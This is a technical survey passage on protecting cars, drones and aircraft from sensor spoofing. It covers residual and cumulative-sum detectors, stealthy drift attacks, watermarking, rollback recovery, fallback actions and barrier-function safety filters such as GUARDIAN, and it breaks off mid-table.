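The results in Al-Eryani's single-author preprint come from simulations, most of them of one six-cell ring, and he had not yet released the code publicly. He found no counterexamples to his first theorem in the 42 configurations he searched. He asks readers to rely on the mechanisms he describes rather than the particular numbers. That caution is fair because the number of channels a system tolerates depends on its layout, so "one" or "six" can't be assumed to hold for an aircraft.

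The impossibility argument carries over best to other vehicles because it needs neither a linear model nor a mobile network. If an attacker can make a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same readings, no monitor that depends on those readings can tell them apart. Engineers can look for such pairs of situations in any vehicle, and the example with two range sensors shows that this can take little mathematics. Engineers also have to check that the vehicle can get into the dangerous situation during the attack.

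The positive result, that enough sensors let the monitor recover the true state despite the attack, needs a new proof for each kind of system. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves the $2q$ condition for differentially flat systems, a class of nonlinear systems that includes common models of cars and quadcopters. Such proofs assume a known formula linking the state to each measurement. No such formula exists for a camera and a neural network that detects pedestrians, so filters for learned perception have to start from a different assumption.

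A designer applying the theorem to a vehicle should set the attack budget by counting the channels each attack can reach, rather than the devices an attacker would have to buy. One transmitter can spoof every satellite receiver on an aircraft at once, so three receivers would all fail together. If the aircraft has only two other independent sources of position, the three false readings win a majority vote.

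The theorem also assumes that the attacker never changes which channels he falsifies. Al-Eryani reports that an attacker who switches between channels defeats some configurations that withstand an attack on a fixed set of channels, but the proof is in a companion paper still in preparation. Switching is realistic on the road, where a car passes one roadside transmitter after another.

A takeover also has worse consequences for a vehicle than for the simulated network. A phone network can run on its recovery controller for hours with somewhat worse service. But a car may be forced to stop somewhere dangerous, such as on the level crossing in the previous section, and an aircraft that an attacker keeps in a holding circle eventually runs out of fuel.

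## Detecting false measurements and recovering control

No detector will catch an attacker who controls enough sensor channels to make an unsafe state look safe, but many attackers control fewer channels or imitate the vehicle's motion imperfectly. Their false readings then disagree with the vehicle's expected motion, so a monitor can detect the attack and switch to a recovery controller that avoids the false data. Detection and recovery both take time, during which the vehicle keeps moving.

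### Residual tests

A residual is the difference between a measurement and what a model of the system predicted. The monitor keeps an estimate $\hat{x}_k$ of the state and repeats four steps at every reading:

1. Predict the measurement from the current estimate.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual measurement to get the residual.
3. Raise an alarm if the residual is too large.
4. Correct the estimate by part of the residual, and use the model and the latest command to move it forward to the next reading.

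For the linear model in the previous section, this means

$$r_k = y_k - C\hat{x}_k, \qquad \hat{x}_{k+1} = A\hat{x}_k + Bu_k + Lr_k.$$

The gain $L$ sets how strongly each measurement corrects the estimate. Engineers usually calculate it with a Kalman filter, which minimizes the expected squared error under ordinary noise.

Suppose the braking car takes ten range readings a second and predicts that the next one will be 48 m. If the sensor reads 48.3 m, the residual is 0.3 m, and a gain of 0.2 moves the estimate by 0.06 m. If it instead reads 58 m, the residual is 10 m, and something is clearly wrong.

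Noise makes every residual differ from zero, so the designer has to decide how large is too large. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, combine the residuals of all the sensors into one number,

$$z_k = r_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r_k,$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the residuals normally vary. For a single sensor, $z_k$ is the square of the residual divided by its standard deviation. If the noise is Gaussian, $z_k$ follows a chi-squared distribution, from which the designer can calculate the threshold for any rate of false alarms.

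If the car's residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4 m, a threshold of 1.03 m gives a false alarm on one reading in 100. At ten readings a second, that is one false alarm every ten seconds. To reduce this to one an hour, the designer has to raise the threshold to 1.68 m, but the test then misses any false reading within 1.68 m of the prediction.

### The cumulative-sum detector

A small residual means little by itself, but twenty in a row are suspicious. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, therefore adds them up:

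$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + |r_k| - b), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

At each step, the detector subtracts the allowance $b$ from the residual's magnitude $|r_k|$ and adds the result to the running sum. It raises an alarm when the sum $S_k$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then resets the sum to zero. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) uses this version, while Murguia and Ruths add up $z_k$ instead of $|r_k|$.

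With an allowance of 0.5 m per step and an alarm that triggers when the sum exceeds 5 m, a constant residual of 1.5 m adds 1 m to the sum at each step and triggers the alarm at the sixth step. A constant residual of 0.5 m adds nothing to the sum.

| Constant residual | Step at which the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | Never |
| 0.6 m | 51 |
| 1 m | 11 |
| 1.5 m | 6 |
| 3 m | 3 |
| 6 m | 1 |

A constant sensor error produces a constant residual only if the false readings don't affect the prediction, as when the monitor uses a trusted starting point and the car's speed to predict the distance. If the readings also correct the estimate, the estimate moves towards the false distance and the residual shrinks. With a gain of 0.2, an error of 1.5 m produces residuals of 1.5 m, 1.2 m, 0.96 m and so on. The sum peaks at about 2.5 m, no alarm sounds, and the monitor's estimate ends up 1.5 m wrong.

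The allowance has to exceed the average residual that noise alone produces, or the sum will climb to the threshold without any attack. For the car, that average is about 0.32 m. For the version that adds up $z_k$, Murguia and Ruths prove that the sum stays bounded if the allowance is larger than the number of measurements. In their simulation of a chemical reactor with three measurements, the sum climbed steadily when they set the allowance only 5 per cent below three.

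A small allowance also requires a high threshold. For the reactor, Murguia and Ruths needed a threshold of 12.3 to keep false alarms to 2 per cent of steps when the allowance was 5 per cent above the minimum, but only 4.1 when it was twice the minimum. A detector tuned to catch very small errors is therefore slower to catch some larger ones.

### Attacks that stay below the threshold

An attacker who knows the detector's settings can make the error in the estimate grow while keeping every residual too small to trigger an alarm. The attacker adds a little to the measured distance, waits for the estimate to follow, and then adds a little more.

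For the car, the greatest drift he can cause in $n$ steps without an alarm is

$$K(\tau + nb),$$

where $K$ is the gain. The first term comes from using up the whole threshold once, and the second from using up the allowance at every step. With $K = 0.2$, $\tau = 5$ m and $b = 0.5$ m, the drift reaches 5.7 m, the car's entire safety margin, after 47 steps or 4.7 seconds. If the monitor only compared each residual with 1.68 m, the attacker would need 1.7 seconds.

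The cumulative sum slows the attacker considerably but does not stop him. Lowering the allowance to 0.35 m, barely above the average noise, would give the car only two more seconds.

Murguia and Ruths derive how much damage such attacks can do in general. If errors in the system die out by themselves, as they do in the chemical reactor, the damage levels off. The limit on the damage is $\sqrt{\alpha/b}$ times larger with a single-reading test than with the cumulative sum, where $\alpha$ is the single-reading threshold for $z_k$. This factor is about 1.5 to 2.1 for two measurements and a false-alarm rate between 1 and 10 per cent. In an unstable system the damage can grow without limit under either test. A car's position is closer to the unstable case, because nothing corrects a wrong position estimate once the attacker controls the readings.

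These calculations assume an attacker who reads the true measurements as they arrive, so he can cancel the noise, and who knows the running total $S_k$ when he starts. An attacker with a roadside transmitter can't read the noise inside the car's receiver, so he has to keep a margin below the alarm threshold, and the drift will be slower. Murguia and Ruths consider the running total an advantage of the cumulative sum, since an attacker can't work it out without the whole history of measurements.

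*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* adds a test of whether the residuals look random. Genuine residuals fall on both sides of zero, but an attacker who pushes the estimate one way needs most residuals to fall on one side. To pass the test, he has to mix in residuals of the opposite sign, ideally as small as possible. If half of all residuals must have the opposite sign, the test roughly halves how fast he can push the estimate. The designer still has to cover the remaining error with a safety margin that works without detecting the attack.

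### Replay attacks and watermarking

A residual test can also miss a replay attack like Stuxnet's. When a plant or vehicle is running steadily, old readings look much like new ones, so the replayed readings match the predictions.

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence in 2009 that engineers now call watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. The physical system responds to this signal, so genuine measurements contain traces of it. If an attacker replays old measurements, they contain traces of an old signal instead, and the residuals grow because the monitor's prediction includes the new one.

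For the car, the watermark could randomly raise or lower the acceleration by 0.5 m/s² for one second at a time. Each change alters the speed by 0.5 m/s, which a speed sensor accurate to 0.1 m/s can easily measure. A recording has an even chance of matching each change, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten in a row. The changes make the ride slightly jerky, and in general a watermark makes control a little worse even when nobody is attacking.

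Watermarking does not catch an attacker who adds a slowly growing error to genuine readings, because the altered readings still contain traces of the secret signal. It also fails if the attacker learns that signal and can simulate the system's response to it.

Researchers are also working on active ways to expose attackers who falsify several kinds of sensor at once. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) simulates a drone with lidar, satellite navigation, inertial sensors and a barometer, and attacks the lidar and the satellite receiver together. The simulation's ordinary residual tests use a 5 per cent significance level. At ten readings a second, each test would raise a false alarm about every two seconds, far too often for a monitor that hands over control at every alarm.

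### Tests on drones and a rover

In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) tested detection and recovery on three real drones, a real rover and two simulated vehicles. They did not have the equipment to attack the sensors physically, so their software added false values to the readings. For example, it shifted the satellite receiver's position readings by 5 to 50 m.

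The DeLorean system starts from an existing residual-based detector, PID-Piper. After an alarm, DeLorean checks separately which sensors are giving false measurements. For each quantity, such as height or turning rate, it measures how much the value changed between successive time steps. If two changes in a row exceed a limit, DeLorean identifies the sensor for that quantity as false. Each limit is three standard deviations above the median change, calculated from 15 to 25 flights or drives without attacks.

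This second check also filters out some false alarms. In simulated flights with a wind of 15 km/h and no attack, three residual-based methods raised false alarms in 15 to 20 per cent of flights, and DeLorean in 5 per cent. But each method was tested on only 20 flights, so DeLorean's 5 per cent is a single flight, and its true rate could be from almost zero to about 25 per cent. On the real vehicles, DeLorean wrongly flagged a sensor in 2 to 6 per cent of cases.

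Finding the false sensors is harder than detecting an attack, because the vehicle blends all its sensors into one estimate. A false reading corrupts the estimate, and true sensors then disagree with it too. In 100 simulated missions, the three residual-based methods identified the false sensors in 56 to 63 per cent of cases on average, and DeLorean in 95 per cent. On the real vehicles, DeLorean identified the false sensors in every case when the attack falsified one or two types of sensor, and in 80 to 100 per cent of cases when it falsified more. Dash and colleagues did not remeasure how many attacks PID-Piper's detector misses, so these figures describe only what happens after an alarm.

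When an attacker added a small constant error to all the sensors, the detector caught it within 3.3 seconds, but it took 15 to 18 seconds to catch a small error in satellite position alone.

DeLorean's own check would have difficulty detecting a slow drift. On one drone, its limits for a change in position were between 3.4 and 5.2 m, so an error that grew by 10 cm per step would not exceed them.

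### How much time recovery has

Detecting an attack is useful only if enough time remains to act on it. Let $t_{\text{detect}}$ be the time from the start of the attack to the alarm, $t_{\text{recover}}$ the time from the alarm until the recovery commands take effect, and $t_{\text{leave}}$ the time from the start of the attack until the vehicle leaves the recoverable set. Safety requires

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{leave}}.$$

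Once the recovery commands have taken effect, the manoeuvre itself may take longer, since the recovery controller can keep the vehicle safe from any recoverable state. But the slowest detections took 15 seconds, in which a drone at 5 m/s covers 75 m and a car at 20 m/s covers 300 m. A detector with that delay protects a drone over an empty field but not one that has to stay 50 m away from a building.

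Researchers have studied how to detect attacks much more than how to respond to them. *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 32 surveys on the security of cyber-physical systems, only eight of which described any response to a detected attack.

Zhang and colleagues' own method calculates the deadline on board. After an alarm, it computes every state the system could be in, then every state the system could reach one step later, two steps later and so on. The deadline is the last step before any of these states is unsafe. In one of their simulations, a vehicle steers by turning its wheels at different speeds, and the attacker falsifies the measured difference in speed. They set the alarm to sound 1.6 seconds after the attack began. The method calculated that three control steps, or 0.06 seconds,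 remained. It met this deadline, which an earlier recovery method missed.

When an attack does not affect the sensors, recovery can be as simple as switching controllers. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) describes a quadcopter with an untrusted main controller and a simple recovery controller on the same small computer. During one flight, a program flooded the link between the controllers with messages, and the quadcopter began to fly in widening circles. The monitor detected that the tilt was too far from its intended value, cut the link and switched to the recovery controller, which steadied the quadcopter. In another flight, the attacker shut down the main controller, and the monitor switched because commands had stopped arriving.

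These flights show that a real drone can recover in mid-air, but the recovery controller had true data throughout. A laboratory motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, and nobody falsified the gyroscope readings. If an attacker had falsified them, both the monitor's tilt check and the recovery controller would have used false values.

### Rolling back to a trusted state

If the current readings are false, the recovery controller can estimate the state by starting from a moment before the attack and calculating forward, using the commands the vehicle has carried out since.

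To recover control, the vehicle needs a record of its past states. Everything recorded during the detection delay is suspect, because the attack may have been under way without an alarm. Zhang and colleagues therefore trust only states older than the longest expected delay. DeLorean records in blocks of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle, and discards the current block when an alarm sounds.

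A longer delay forces the vehicle to start from an older state, and the calculated position becomes less accurate with every step since then. Suppose the model is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ in each step. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error after $i$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} |A|^j,$$

where $|A|$ is the largest factor by which the model can magnify an error in one step. If $|A| = 1$, the bound after 60 steps is $60\varepsilon$. If $|A| = 1.05$, it is about $354\varepsilon$.

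Their method then searches for a sequence of commands that keeps the system in a safe set at every step and brings it to a target by the deadline. The target may contain only states that some constant command can maintain, such as level flight at a steady height. The method also shrinks the safe set and the target by the largest possible error, so that a plan that works for the model also works for the real system. If the limits on the states and commands are linear, this search is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

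Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five simulated systems, including a quadcopter and an aircraft's pitch control, against three kinds of attack. It succeeded in all 15 cases, and the calculation never took more than 55 per cent of one control step. The guarantee depends on a good estimate of when the attack began, which they assume the detector supplies. A slow drift has no obvious beginning, so that assumption is weakest against the careful attackers described above. The method also can't guarantee that a safe list of commands exists, and there may be none if detection comes too late.

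In one simulated flight, DeLorean recovered the drone even though some of the trusted history was false. The attacker had raised the error gradually, and the attack lasted beyond the first block without an alarm. The drone was 3.28 m off its path when the detector caught the attack.

### Replacing only the false sensors

Zhang and colleagues' method ignores every sensor after an alarm, even if only one is false. Dash and colleagues tested a later method of the same kind on a real drone by falsifying the readings from its satellite receiver and accelerometer during take-off and again during landing. The method also ignored the drone's barometer, which was still working, so the drone had no measurement of its height and climbed to 18 m instead of 10 m. It later landed 15 m from its destination.

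In a similar flight, DeLorean ignored only the sensors it had identified as spoofed and continued to use the others. The drone stayed within 1.5 m of its path during the attack at take-off and landed at its destination.

Dash and colleagues also compared four recovery methods in simulation. Two of them use a model to calculate substitute values. The "software sensor" method calculates what a real sensor should be reading, and PID-Piper calculates the commands themselves with a learned model. The table gives the percentage of missions that ended within 10 m of the destination without a crash or a stall.

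| Types of sensor attacked | Software sensors | PID-Piper | Rollback for all sensors | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 88 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 82 |

The substitutes worked reasonably well when most of the real sensors could still correct them, but failed when those sensors also gave false readings. With three or more types of sensor under attack, every vehicle that relied on the software sensors or PID-Piper crashed. With all five types under attack, DeLorean had no true sensor left and did no better than the method that ignores them all. On the real vehicles, DeLorean succeeded in every mission with up to three types under attack and in 80 per cent of missions with all five, without any crashes.

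A drone can complete a mission even when an attacker falsifies every sensor reading, because the attack is temporary. Dash and colleagues assumed that an attacker's equipment reaches 200 m at most, so the drone has to manage only until it is out of range. An attacker who follows the drone, or sets up several transmitters, would prevent it from getting out of range.

A completed mission also does not prove safety. Dash and colleagues assumed that the path had no obstacles, and they counted a mission as successful if the vehicle arrived within 10 m of its destination. A 10 m error would exceed the braking car's 5.7 m margin.

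### Drift without an outside reference

Inertial navigation is the most common substitute for satellite positioning. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the vehicle's motion, and a computer adds up the accelerations to get the vehicle's speed and then its position. Inertial navigation uses no radio signals, so spoofing the satellite receiver doesn't affect it.

Small errors in the acceleration also add up. A constant error, or bias, of $a$ produces a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ after time $t$. With an uncorrected bias of 0.05 m/s², the position is wrong by 2.5 m after 10 seconds and by 90 m after 60 seconds. The error reaches the car's 5.7 m margin after about 15 seconds, roughly as long as the slowest detections took in the tests.

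Even a good accelerometer can give a bias this large. If the computer's estimate of which way is down is off by 0.3 degrees, the computer counts about 0.05 m/s² of gravity as horizontal acceleration. Better instruments drift more slowly, but still without limit unless something outside the vehicle corrects them.

In a drone swarm, a few drones can supply that correction to the rest. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) studies an attack that shifts the apparent position of every drone in a swarm by the same amount. The distances between the drones remain correct, so comparing positions within the swarm doesn't reveal the attack. The defence gives some drones an absolute position reference that doesn't use satellites, such as a camera that recognises the ground. The others work out their positions from their measured distances to these drones.

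During the attack, the drones with a reference recovered their positions to within 0.45 m, and those without one to within 0.56 m. The references can also be wrong. When all of them drifted in the same direction as the attack, a simple comparison detected the attack only 12 per cent of the time, but comparing the references with data from an earlier, clean period raised this to 97 per cent. Like rollback, this method requires a clean period.

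*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) presents another method, LASE-AD, which accounts for the uncertainty of the alarms themselves. It treats an alarm as evidence about which sensors are false and probes the system to learn more before relying on them. In tests on a simulated cart that balances a pole, LASE-AD clearly outperformed existing methods when attacks were long or affected several sensors. It has not yet been tested on real vehicles.

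### Choosing a fallback action

When the vehicle can no longer estimate its state well enough to continue, it needs a fallback action that works without the suspect sensor. The right action depends on the vehicle and its surroundings.

| Fallback action | Measurements it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A car brakes in a straight line | Very few | Traffic behind it, or a bad place to stop |
| A multirotor lands where it is | Tilt and height | Water, people or traffic below |
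| A multirotor hovers | Tilt, height, and position or ground speed | A false position moves it |
| A fixed-wing aircraft circles | Tilt, airspeed and height | Wind, high ground and lack of fuel |
| A drone returns home | Tilt, height and position | It flies to the wrong place |

A car has the easiest fallback, because it can stop and stay stopped. A multirotor drone can land, but it drifts with the wind if it has no measurement of its position or ground speed. A descent from 50 m at 2 m/s takes 25 seconds, and a 5 m/s wind could carry the drone as far as 125 m in that time.

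The ground below a drone may also be unsuitable for landing. In July 2023, after a technical fault during a light show in Melbourne, as many as 440 of 500 drones tried to make emergency landings in the Yarra River, and almost 350 were lost in the water. Nobody was hurt, but it would have been a disaster if 440 drones had come down on a crowd. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, uses the case to argue that designers need to specify where a drone should not land. Dash and colleagues also warn that if a drone lands whenever it detects an attack, the attacker may be able to capture it.

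A fixed-wing aircraft can circle using only airspeed and tilt measurements, but a 10 m/s wind will carry the circle 600 m downwind every minute. The crew or the recovery controller therefore soon needs a rough estimate of position, if only to avoid mountains.

Returning home is a common fallback for drones that lose contact with their operator, but it is a bad one when the satellite position is false. If an attacker makes the drone's position appear 300 m too far east, the drone will stop 300 m west of its home. By changing the false position during the flight, the attacker can lead the drone almost anywhere. They can also trigger the return by jamming the operator's radio link.

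The monitor should choose the fallback according to which sensor is compromised. A multirotor can usually still land if its satellite receiver is under attack, but it can't hover, fly home or land under control if sound has disabled its gyroscopes.

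## Acting safely on a bounded error in the estimated state

A vehicle can also stay safe without detecting an attack. The designer assumes a bound on the error in the estimated state, and the monitor allows only actions that are safe for every state within that bound of the estimate. Slow drifts and small offsets that residual tests miss then do no harm, as long as the error they cause stays within the bound.

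### The braking car with a margin

As an earlier section showed, if the range sensor may read up to 10 m too long, a car travelling at 20 m/s must brake when the reading falls to 49.3 m instead of 39.3 m. If the sensor does read 10 m too long, the car stops just at the wall. If the sensor is accurate, the car brakes half a second earlier than necessary and stops 10 m short. If the sensor reads 10 m too short, the car stops 20 m short.

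Half a second matters little on an open road, but the 10 m margin is more restrictive elsewhere. If the sensor's range is only 60 m, the margin lowers the highest speed from which the car can always stop from about 25 m/s to just under 23 m/s. At walking pace the car needs almost no distance to stop, but it must still allow the full 10 m. It therefore has to stop whenever the sensor reads 10 m, so it can't park or pull up behind another car at traffic lights. It would need a sensor with a smaller error bound for low speeds.

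Errors in several quantities add up. If the measured speed of 20 m/s may also be wrong by 2 m/s, the monitor has to use 22 m/s, and the car needs 46.9 m to stop from that speed. Adding the 10 m range error moves the trigger to 56.9 m.

The guarantee fails if the error exceeds the bound. With the trigger at 49.3 m, a range error of 12 m makes the car hit the wall at 4.9 m/s, and an error of 20 m makes it hit at 11 m/s. The method raises no alarm when this happens, because it doesn't include attack detection.

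### Measurement-robust barrier functions

A safety filter needs the same margin in a more general form. The ordinary filter checks a command against one state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, start from a stricter requirement. Let $X$ be the set of states that could have produced the measurement. The filter is safe if

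$$\max_{u}\,\min_{x \in X}\,\big[L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x))\big] \ge 0.$$

The maximum comes before the minimum because the filter has to choose a single command without knowing the true state, and that command must pass the test for every state the error bound allows.

Checking every state in $X$ is usually too slow, so Dean and colleagues check only the estimate $\hat{x}$ and demand a surplus there:

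$$L_f h(\hat{x}) + L_g h(\hat{x})\,u + \alpha(h(\hat{x})) \ge \varepsilon\,(\lambda_f + \lambda_\alpha + \lambda_g \|u\|).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible error. The constants $\lambda_f$, $\lambda_\alpha$ and $\lambda_g$ are the fastest rates at which $L_f h$, $\alpha(h)$ and $L_g h$ can change as the state changes. The right-hand side is therefore at least as large as the effect the error could have on the left-hand side. A command that satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the original safe set, provided the error never exceeds $\varepsilon$.

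When only the car's range measurement has an error, the condition amounts to subtracting 10 m from $h$. At a measured range of 60 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the ordinary filter lets the car accelerate at up to 2 m/s², while the measurement-robust filter makes it brake at 1 m/s² or harder.

The surplus grows with the size of the command, because an error in the state also makes the command's effect uncertain. This can leave the filter with no acceptable command. Dean and colleagues show that one exists if

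$$\varepsilon < \max\left\{\frac{\|L_g h(\hat{x})\|}{\lambda_g},\; \frac{L_f h(\hat{x}) + \alpha(h(\hat{x}))}{\lambda_f + \lambda_\alpha}\right\}.$$

For a solution to exist, either the command must have a larger effect than the uncertainty about that effect, or the system must be safe by some margin without the command. The result assumes that the actuators can deliver any command. Even where a solution exists, the filter can be too cautious, because its constants are set by the steepest place in the safe set but apply throughout it.

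Designers often let the command violate the condition but penalise violations heavily in the optimisation. The filter then always produces a command, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that it may no longer enforce safety.

The method was tested on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must balance. When the measured pitch angle was off by 0.2, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated the position and pitch. With the measurement-robust filter, the Segway stayed safe in that run, but the theorem did not strictly cover it, because the largest error was 0.201 and the filter allowed for only 0.2.

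### Robust barrier functions

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, developed a filter that engineers can build without knowing the size of the error. They treat an error in the state as an error in the command. A filter that reads the wrong state sends the wrong command, and the system responds as it would to a faulty actuator. To absorb the difference, they add a term to the ordinary condition:

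$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \ge \gamma_1 \|L_g h(x)\| + \gamma_2 \|L_g h(x)\|^2.$$

At run time, the filter uses the estimate in place of $x$. If the resulting command error $\bar{d}$ is no larger than $\gamma_1$, the system stays in the original safe set. If it is larger, the system may leave that set but stays where

$$h(x) \ge \alpha^{-1}\!\left(-\frac{(\bar{d} - \gamma_1)^2}{4\gamma_2}\right).$$

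With $\alpha(h) = h$ and both constants equal to 1, $h$ can fall to −1 under a command error of 3. For the car, $h$ is the distance left over after a full stop, so the car could need one metre more than it has. Whether this is a graceful failure depends on what lies just outside the safe set. The car would hit a wall there unless the designer had put a buffer in front of it, in which case the car would use up part of the buffer.

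Engineers still need an error bound to know which of the two guarantees they have. For a general continuous controller, the theorem of Nanayakkara and colleagues holds only up to a second error threshold, although they say in their introduction that the state remains bounded whatever the error. Going beyond that threshold requires a controller whose command changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state.

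The existence of an ordinary barrier function guarantees that a robust one exists only if the actuators have no limits. For the car at 20 m/s and $h = 0$, the ordinary condition already requires full braking at 6 m/s². With both constants equal to 1, the robust condition requires 10.3 m/s², which the brakes can't deliver. The designer would have to assume weaker brakes when choosing $h$, to keep some braking force in reserve.

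Larger constants do not always give more protection. They make the command more sensitive to the estimate, so the same error in the estimated state causes a larger error in the command. Nanayakkara and colleagues advise starting with small constants and raising them gradually.

In their main simulation, a wheeled robot had to follow a winding path that ran partly outside a corridor, while false estimates always placed the robot further inside the corridor than it was. The ordinary filter failed with an error as small as 0.1. Robust filters kept the robot inside for errors up to a threshold that depended on the constants. But with both constants set to 2 and an error of 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and did not follow the path.

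In another simulation, the system started slightly outside its safe set. With a large enough error, the measurement-robust filter let the state grow without limit, while the robust filter kept it bounded. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes a variant that adjusts the extra term during operation to be less cautious.

### Barrier functions for spoofed sensors

An attacker who can write any value into a sensor respects no error bound. The filter that Tan and colleagues proposed in 2024 for linear systems instead limits the number of false sensors. As an earlier section explained, a monitor can then list every state that fits the data. The states on the list may lie far apart, so a margin around a single estimate would be useless, and the filter applies the barrier condition to each state separately. If the safe set is $Hx + q \ge 0$, the command must satisfy

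$$H(Ax + Bu) + q \ge (1 - \gamma)(Hx + q) \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ on the list}.$$

Each possible state may lose at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its remaining distance to the limit in one step. In a simulation with $\gamma = 0.05$, the vehicle described earlier, with duplicate position and velocity sensors, had to stay inside a square extending 4 units from the centre in each direction. The attacker falsified three of its eight sensors. Four states fitted the data, putting the vehicle at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) or (2, 2). The filter could not identify the true state, but its commands kept both the true trajectory and the attacker's false one inside the square.

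Noise makes it harder to find a command that satisfies all the conditions. In their later work on drones, Tan and colleagues replace each possible state with a small box and subtract a penalty from each condition, much as the measurement-robust filter does. The box gets larger when the sensors assumed to be genuine determine the state poorly.

Listing the states also takes time. With three false sensors out of eight, the monitor has to try 56 combinations, and with six out of 20 it has to try 38,760. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, avoid listing the states by calculating a cautious bound on the barrier condition directly from past data. This is much faster, but the resulting command may restrict the vehicle more than necessary. They offer an intermediate version that uses some of the saved time to make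 the bound less cautious.

### GUARDIAN: bounding what a neural network sees

None of these methods provides a way to obtain the error bound when a neural network estimates the state from an image that an attacker may have altered. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) calculates the bound while the system is running.

Rober and colleagues assume that the attacker can change each number in the image by at most $\epsilon$, so the true image lies within $\epsilon$ of the one the system received. Software for neural network verification then finds two linear functions of the image, one that is never above the network's output and one that is never below it. These bound what the network would have estimated from any possible true image. Widening this range by the largest error the network makes on genuine images gives a box $\bar{X}$ that contains the true state.

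Suppose the network estimates that an aircraft is 4 m left of a runway's centreline. If the possible true images would give estimates from 2 to 7 m, and the network can be wrong by up to 0.5 m on a true image, the aircraft is between 1.5 and 7.5 m left of the centreline.

The filter uses the value function $V$ from the first section, which is zero or more wherever some sequence of commands can keep the system out of harm. Let $F(x,u,d)$ be the next state under command $u$ and disturbance $d$. GUARDIAN scores a command by its worst outcome over all possible states and disturbances,

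$$\Phi(\bar{X}, u) = \min_{x \in \bar{X}}\,\min_{d}\,V(F(x,u,d)),$$

and then chooses the command by a simple rule:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } \Phi(\bar{X}, u_{\text{des}}) \ge 0,\\ \arg\max_{u}\,\Phi(\bar{X}, u) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the main controller's command is safe for every state in the box, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the command whose worst-case outcome over those states is best.

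That best worst case may still be negative, which would mean that no command saves every state in the box. The proof covers this situation with two assumptions. The first is that near the edge of the recoverable set, $V$ is smooth and the same direction of command makes neighbouring states safer. Engineers can check this in advance. The second is that the attack and the network's error are small enough that all the doubtful states in the box lie in one region where the same direction makes them safer, and the remaining states are so safe that no command could endanger them in one step. Engineers have to check this second assumption at run time, because the size of the box depends on the image.

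The proof is by induction. Suppose the true state is recoverable now. If the filter lets the main controller's command through, that command is safe for every state in the box, including the true one. If the filter intervenes, some command would keep the true state recoverable, but the filter cannot identify it. However, the safer direction is the same for all the doubtful states, and the filter's command goes as far in that direction as the actuator allows. It is therefore at least as good for the true state as the unknown command. The true state stays recoverable, although some other states in the box may not be.

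### The taxiing test

Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A network estimated the aircraft's sideways position and heading from 8-by-16-pixel images made with the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The aircraft had to stay within 10 m of the centreline and could steer by up to 12 degrees. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.021, about 2 per cent of the full range if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

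GUARDIAN kept the aircraft on the runway during an attack that steered it off when GUARDIAN was not used. Between 233 and 236 m along the runway, the box of possible states extended past the edge, and the filter responded with a full right turn. Each step took 0.032 seconds to calculate on a desktop computer, about a third of the 0.1 seconds available.

Rober and colleagues checked the theorem by sampling 100,000 trajectories that the aircraft might have followed, given the boxes. If a sampled state left the box, they moved it back inside, since a state outside it would have contradicted the image. All the trajectories stayed on the runway. The samples are possible versions of one attacked run, so they support the proof in that scenario but don't show how GUARDIAN handles different attacks.

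In a further simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. An attack pulled the estimate towards the centre of a 10 m square so that the vehicle would drift outwards. An ordinary reachability filter failed to keep the vehicle in the square, but GUARDIAN succeeded in all the trajectories shown. GUARDIAN also intervened more strongly where the arrangement of the landmarks made the estimate easier to falsify.

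### Comparison with barrier functions

Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with three barrier-function filters on a system whose single state variable had to stay between −1 and 1. They chose a sensor whose formula implies that a measurement error of 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 0.4 near the lower limit but only about 0.02 near the upper one. The main controller's target was first −0.95 and then 0.95.

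| Filter | Measurement error of 0.1 | Measurement error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
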